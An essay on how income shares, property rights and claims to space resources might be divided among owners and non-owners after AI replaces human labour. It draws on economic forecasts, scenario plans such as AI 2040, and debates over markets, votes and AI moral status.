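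At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described a rupture in the world order. He said countries like his had long known that the story of a rules-based order was partly false, because the strongest countries exempted themselves when it suited them. He urged middle powers to act together.

Goettlich thinks such events are more likely to change how the rule against conquest applies than to abolish it. Something similar could happen to property rights in an AI economy. Courts might keep enforcing contracts between powerful owners while the law gradually stopped covering everyone else.

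### What a country has that a person lacks

Even the weakest country has an organisation that can act for it. Luxembourg has ministers, ambassadors, police and a seat at the United Nations, where its vote in the General Assembly counts as much as China's. When a larger country threatens it, its officials are responsible for noticing and asking for help. The non-owners may be far more numerous, but they have no such organisation unless they control a government, a union or some other body that can bargain for them.

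A country can also choose among protectors. Singapore can move a little closer to Washington or Beijing, and both know it could turn to the other. Non-owners would have a similar choice if they could move their savings, or themselves, between several AI companies or governments competing for their support, but not if a single company controlled the systems that ran the banks and the borders.

The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because domestic law is normally much stronger than international law. A Luxembourger doesn't need an army to stop a richer neighbour from moving into her house. She can call the police, and the neighbour will probably lose in court and obey the ruling. If that legal system survived, the non-owners would be safer than any small state.

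But a state can also turn its legal system against its citizens. A parliament can quickly change their property rights and send officials to enforce the change, whereas no foreign government can end Luxembourg's sovereignty just by passing a law. A strong legal order therefore makes people safer than small states only while they have some control over it or whoever controls it has a reason to protect them. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated their people well for the last two or three centuries because the states needed them.

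Robin Hanson's "Prefer Law to Values" compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. This comparison may fit individuals better than the one with Luxembourg. A retiree abroad may have no job, no vote and few friends, but she can live well if the locals apply the same property law to her as to themselves. Many people do live like this, though most of them could go home if the law changed, and their own government would ask questions if someone took their house.

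## Weighing claims to a share of the long-run future

A comfortable retiree abroad might still mind lacking a vote if her grandchildren were going to live there or she had strong views about what the country should become. The non-owners could have the same concerns even if they were certain to stay rich and safe forever. In that case, premises 1 and 3 would hold, and critics of relative decline would have to show that people have reasons to care about the future beyond their own welfare.

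### Comfort and other aims

Extra money does less for people the more they already have. Economists often model this with log utility, in which satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds the same amount. In the running case, the non-owners gain:

ln(600) − ln(60) = ln(10) ≈ 2.3

They would need an income of 6,000 to gain another 2.3. So a person who cares only about living well has less reason to fight over extra income as she gets richer.

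Some aims have proportional returns instead. Someone who wants to preserve wilderness, create happy lives or spread her religion may think the second million acres, lives or converts matter as much as the first. This alone does not make a falling share bad, because non-owners whose income rises from 60 to 600 can do ten times as much for such aims.

The share of income matters when people divide something that growth cannot increase, like the plots on the coast. Galaxies are also limited, because the expansion of the universe restricts how many anyone can ever reach. If people divide the reachable galaxies in proportion to income, the non-owners get 60% of them under the old distribution and 6% under the new one.

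How much a non-owner loses by this depends on what she thinks of the owners' plans. Let k be the value she places on a galaxy in the owners' hands, when one in the non-owners' hands is worth 1:

value of the future to her = non-owners' share + (k × owners' share)

| Her view of the owners' use of a galaxy | k | Value at the old shares | Value at the new shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the non-owners' use | 1 | 100 | 100 |
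| Half as good | 0.5 | 80 | 53 |
| Worthless | 0 | 60 | 6 |
| As bad as the non-owners' use is good | −1 | 20 | −88 |

The collapse in share matters little to her if both groups want much the same things. But if she expects the owners to fill their galaxies with something terrible, it is a disaster, even though she lives in luxury.

A single non-owner's share was always tiny, so her main loss is the influence of people who agree with her. Some owners may share her views, but a small group can easily leave out a minority's values. If 5% of people hold some view, there is a 54% chance that none of twelve owners chosen at random from the population holds it, and the founders of AI companies are not a random sample of humanity.

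### How ownership could drift to a few

In December 2025, Trammell and Patel described how shares might continue to diverge after AI replaces human labour. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow until wars, reckless heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital and labour needed each other. When rich people bought more hammers, there were too few workers to use them, so each hammer became less useful and each worker more valuable. Saving by the rich thus lowered interest rates and raised wages. Robots that work without people would remove this check on inequality.

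After that, differences in saving would decide who owned what. Suppose two heirs start with equal fortunes and earn 20% a year. One reinvests 90% of her returns and the other reinvests half, so their fortunes grow by 18% and 10% a year. After fifty years the second heir is 117 times as rich as at the start, but his share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to about 3%. He could not regain his share by working, because nobody would need his labour.

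Rich people may also earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel point out that new companies often grow fastest while they are still private and ordinary savers cannot buy shares. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poorer households hold much of their wealth as houses, which do not help build robots, and about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth.

Trammell and Patel estimate that income inequality would be extreme even if everyone saved the same fraction and earned the same return. They suggest that the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when incomes are equal and 1 when one person receives everything, might settle around 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. With unequal saving and returns, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started richest, saved most and took enough risk to grow without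 going bankrupt. Poor countries would also stop catching up, since they now do so largely by combining imported machines with underused workers.

This forecast assumes that machines are plentiful and can make everything people value, or a close substitute. It also assumes that no great shock wipes out fortunes, that the rich do not become far more generous, and that property rights survive, which *On Owning Galaxies* doubts. Trammell and Patel think a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries, would be essentially the only way to stop the divergence. They also mention forcing the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, much as American law requires of charitable foundations.

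Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. He argues that labour's share would vanish only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital kept growing faster than labour forever. The second condition requires investment to stay profitable no matter how many machines already exist. A shortage of land or energy could prevent this, and so could rapid progress, because new machines make old ones obsolete.

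Savers who want a 4% annual return will buy machines that lose 10% of their value each year only if the machines earn 14%. If the annual loss is 30%, the figure Trammell and Patel cite for AI chips, the machines must earn 34%. Investors would then stop adding capital sooner, perhaps while workers still received a substantial part of total income.

Albrecht also thinks a capital tax would hurt workers during the transition. If the government took half of the return after depreciation, savers who wanted 4% would invest only in projects that yielded 8%. Companies would buy fewer machines, and workers who still needed machines to do their jobs would earn less.

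His objection makes a large difference to the running case. If labour kept 30% of the final income of 10,000 and the non-owners did most of the work, they would receive about 3,000 rather than 600. But their share would still have halved, and patient savers could keep buying up other people's capital even if the total stopped growing.

Stopping the divergence would not give everyone's values an equal chance either. Trammell and Patel note that if governments permanently capped inequality, the future could belong to whichever groups had the most children. In a comment on their essay, the contributor to *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that culture shapes people's preferences. If AI systems came to shape culture, people might keep their capital and their votes but use them for ends they would now reject.

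### A plan for dividing space

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) comes close to describing a world in which everyone is rich and safe. It presents its scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and humanity delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) until 2040.

Material hardship ends long before then. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which average real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a "citizen's dividend" that pays each person $25,000 a year when it begins in 2033 and $1.6 million by 2035.

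The scenario covers space in an epilogue and in a supplement listed under "Speculative Analysis". Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains that the team moved this material out of the main text because they feared that auctions of galaxies would put off officials in Washington. The plan gives claims on space resources to everyone and lets people sell them. It also sets some universal limits, including bans on slavery and torture.

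The supplement considers making the division less abrupt by requiring people to wait before selling, or by having governments distribute 10% of resources at once, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium, according to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong. The epilogue includes a plan to give 10% of resources to people who had behaved altruistically. According to the reply, the authors also warn that if people expect to divide the future by bargaining power, they will spend the critical years competing for position instead of reducing the danger from AI.

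Since people can exchange their claims for property on Earth, those who are rich before superintelligence could end up with most of space. One commenter in an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040* doubted this. The commenter argued that giving everyone roughly a ten-billionth of the reachable universe would flood the market, and that there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority.

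A rough calculation supports some of this doubt. Suppose the world's assets are worth $500 trillion today and grow 200-fold, and the rich spend half of them on claims. They could offer each of 8 billion people about $6.3 million, or roughly four years of the dividend at its 2035 level. Many people would accept that in exchange for a galaxy they never expected to visit, but those with strong views about the future might refuse. Influence would then depend on both wealth and how much people cared about the future.

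### Whether resources buy years of life

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue* argues that the AI Futures Project should not treat a permanent underclass as acceptable, though its author would feel lucky to get the future the project describes. It rejects the assumption that extra wealth has diminishing returns to welfare for people as rich as they would be in that future. A bigger mansion soon stops adding much to anyone's life, but extra years of life might keep adding to it. Staying alive and thinking both use energy, and a thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one. Someone with a single galaxy would therefore have to die about a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand.

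If this is right, log utility badly understates what the non-owners lose, and they have a complaint about their own welfare after all. But a non-owner whose resources rose tenfold would live ten times as long as her old resources allowed, so she is worse off only compared with a more equal division. People also probably would not value the trillionth year as much as the eightieth. The argument is stronger if resources determine whether someone survives at all, as when a rich country rations a medicine that a poor patient cannot buy.

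The reply makes a more immediate point about incentives. If people believe that their wealth on the day AI overtakes them will fix their position forever, they have a reason to gamble, cut corners and oppose any safety rule that delays their gains. This would endanger everyone, including people who do not care about owning a share of the galaxies.

One proposal in the reply is to make claims inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. Bans on selling organs are a precedent, as is the US rule that people cannot sign away their Social Security benefits. The reply's contrasting example is Russia after the Soviet Union, where citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few people controlled much of the economy.

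Inalienable claims prevent that outcome but also stop trades that both sides want. A woman with no interest in distant stars could not exchange her claim for a larger garden. Her claim might also be worth little if she had to hire other people's probes to reach the stars, since the probes' owners could charge nearly everything the claim yielded. A ban on sales would need to come with guaranteed transport at a fair price.

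The reply also suggests leaving most of space unallocated for now. People would divide everything within the first 1,000 light-years now, and later competitions or civic processes would assign each further shell of 1,000 light-years. Since our galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, even a very unfair first round would commit only a tiny part of what people could eventually reach, and people could correct mistakes from one round in the next.

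A commenter objected that people could win later rounds by cloning themselves or by secretly raising loyal descendants. The author answered that the rules could count all clones as one person, but this is harder to apply to descendants who merely happen to agree. Another commenter thought that great inequality would keep growing, because the rich would use their property to obtain favourable laws and then take still more. A more hopeful comment was that redistribution would become popular once wealth was no longer a reward for work and nobody could dream of earning a fortune, but this matters only if popular policies still pass.

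### Keeping decisions open

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that, before anyone holds an auction, one country or company could seize unowned resources in the solar system and so make a temporary technological lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured a large part of the rest could outgrow every rival without attacking anyone or taking anything others already owned. Under Nozick's proviso, other countries might have no complaint, since they would be no worse off than if that energy had gone to waste.

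Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), a podcast episode with the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson, considers who might get a head start in space. SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in regular use. Early arrivals could occupy scarce orbits, gain experience and build with material already in space instead of launching it from Earth. The episode also considers whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to do this but choose not to use it.

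Governments have begun to state their ambitions. On 3 November 2026 President Trump issued an "American Declaration of Freedom in Space", which looks forward to human settlement of the solar system and beyond (Smith, 2026, *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*). It calls for "a permanent presence by American citizens" (Novelly, 2026, *Trump calls for space development on election night*). The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but lawyers still argue about who owns what a company extracts there.

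*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that any major new institution for governing AI be explicitly temporary, lapsing unless its members reauthorise it. The model is Intelsat, an American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat started in 1964 under interim agreements. Negotiations over permanent agreements began in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. Other countries were more willing to join because the initial terms, which favoured the United States, were temporary.

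Whether an expiry date helps the weak depends on what happens if talks fail. Intelsat's members wanted a network that covered their countries, so they had a reason to reach a new agreement. If a treaty limiting claims in space expired, the country with the most rockets might prefer not to replace it. A safer clause would keep the limits in force until members agreed on new ones.

Distance is a further problem because nobody can promptly punish a crime in another galaxy. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes sending superintelligent surveillance along with the settlers. The name comes from Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property. The system could stop an aggressor on the spot, but somebody would have to write its instructions before launch, and later generations might never catch up with the probe to change them. People without influence when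 the instructions are written could permanently lose their say over the places the probes reach.

### Markets, votes and fanatics

*Liberalism Forever*, an essay from August 2026, defends markets and democracy for the far future. Markets let people pursue different aims without first agreeing on what is good, and elections let people change rules that have turned out badly.

But voting and markets distribute influence very differently. If non-owners are 95% of the population, equal votes give them 95% of the say over space, while a market gives them about 6%. Dividing half of space by vote and half by wealth would give them 50.5%. A liberal who wants both institutions still has to decide how much each should control, and who gets a vote when it is cheap to copy a mind.

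Giving everyone a share also gives one to people with terrible plans. In the Alignment Forum discussion, a commenter objected to handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Bans on slavery and torture would not prevent every abuse, and even a harmless but stagnant society would waste a galaxy that others could have put to better use.

Another participant answered that the obvious alternative is an all-out struggle over whose values win. Europeans once fought wars over religion, each side convinced that the other's victory would be a catastrophe, and agreeing to tolerate each other worked better. A right to leave would protect people born into a harsh society. Few dogmas, moreover, survive unchanged for more than several centuries.

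That last assumption may fail once AI can enforce belief. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that believers could tell their AI systems to keep them faithful, and others might copy them to prove their loyalty. A respondent suggested a rule against permanent commitments that people make without understanding what they are giving up. This would limit a freedom many believers value but protect their children's freedom to disagree.

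Some participants would rather have AI systems work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, an idea known as coherent extrapolated volition. One AI Futures Project author similarly said that by this stage humanity should mostly hand such questions over to AI systems, if they are philosophically competent. A good method for doing this would make wealth shares less important. But people would need to trust whoever designed it, and one participant admitted that nobody had yet explained the idea in a paragraph that most people would accept as fair.

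### Reasons to accept a smaller share

Perhaps no one is entitled to influence later generations. The Victorians had strong views on religion, marriage and empire, and we do not think we wronged them by abandoning those views. A non-owner can reasonably demand a say in the laws she lives under, but it is much less clear that she can demand 60% of the say, or any fixed share, over how people live in a million years.

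This argument weakens the owners' claim at least as much as the non-owners'. If nobody may bind the distant future, receiving 94% of present income doesn't give anyone the right to do so. The argument supports leaving decisions open rather than letting the richest people make them. Where someone has to decide before a probe leaves, an equal say for everyone alive is easier to justify to those left out than a say proportional to wealth.

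Another reason for calm is that people with different aims can trade. Suppose the non-owners mostly want to preserve the Earth and the nearest stars, and the owners want as much computing power as possible, wherever it is. The non-owners could give up nearly all of their 6% of distant galaxies in return for a guarantee that nobody will touch the nearby stars. Both groups would then get almost everything they want, so the fall from 60% to 6% would have harmed the non-owners very little.

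Such bargains work best when some people's aims are easy to satisfy. If 8 billion people each wanted only one galaxy and there were 20 billion within reach, 12 billion would be left for those who always want more. Trade helps much less when aims conflict directly. If non-owners want no one to create minds that suffer, and some owners want to create trillions of them, a group with 6% of the resources may be unable to offer enough to stop it. Trade also gives people a reason to threaten things that others care about, unless the law forbids such threats.

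Matthew Barnett challenges the assumption that humans ought to keep most of the future. He argues that AI systems may be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. A falling human share could then be good, because the resources would benefit AIs instead. If AI minds needed so little energy that one could live as good a life as a human on a thousandth of the resources, the same galaxy would support a thousand times as many good lives.

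Fairness might even require a small human share. If 8 billion humans lived alongside 8 trillion AI systems with equal moral standing, an equal division would give humanity about 0.1%. A non-owner who bases her claim on equality could not easily reject this result just because the others were machines. She could object that headcounts cannot be the only basis for a fair division, because whoever copied AI systems fastest would get the largest share.

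Nobody knows whether future AI systems will have experiences. If they do not, resources spent on their goals might benefit no one. Even if they do, they should not necessarily be in charge, since humans who kept control could also choose to create AI systems that live well. Barnett's conclusion also depends on the claim that AI systems would use the future about as well as humans would. And in the running case, the non-owners may be losing share to a few rich humans, whose interests matter no more than the non-owners' do.
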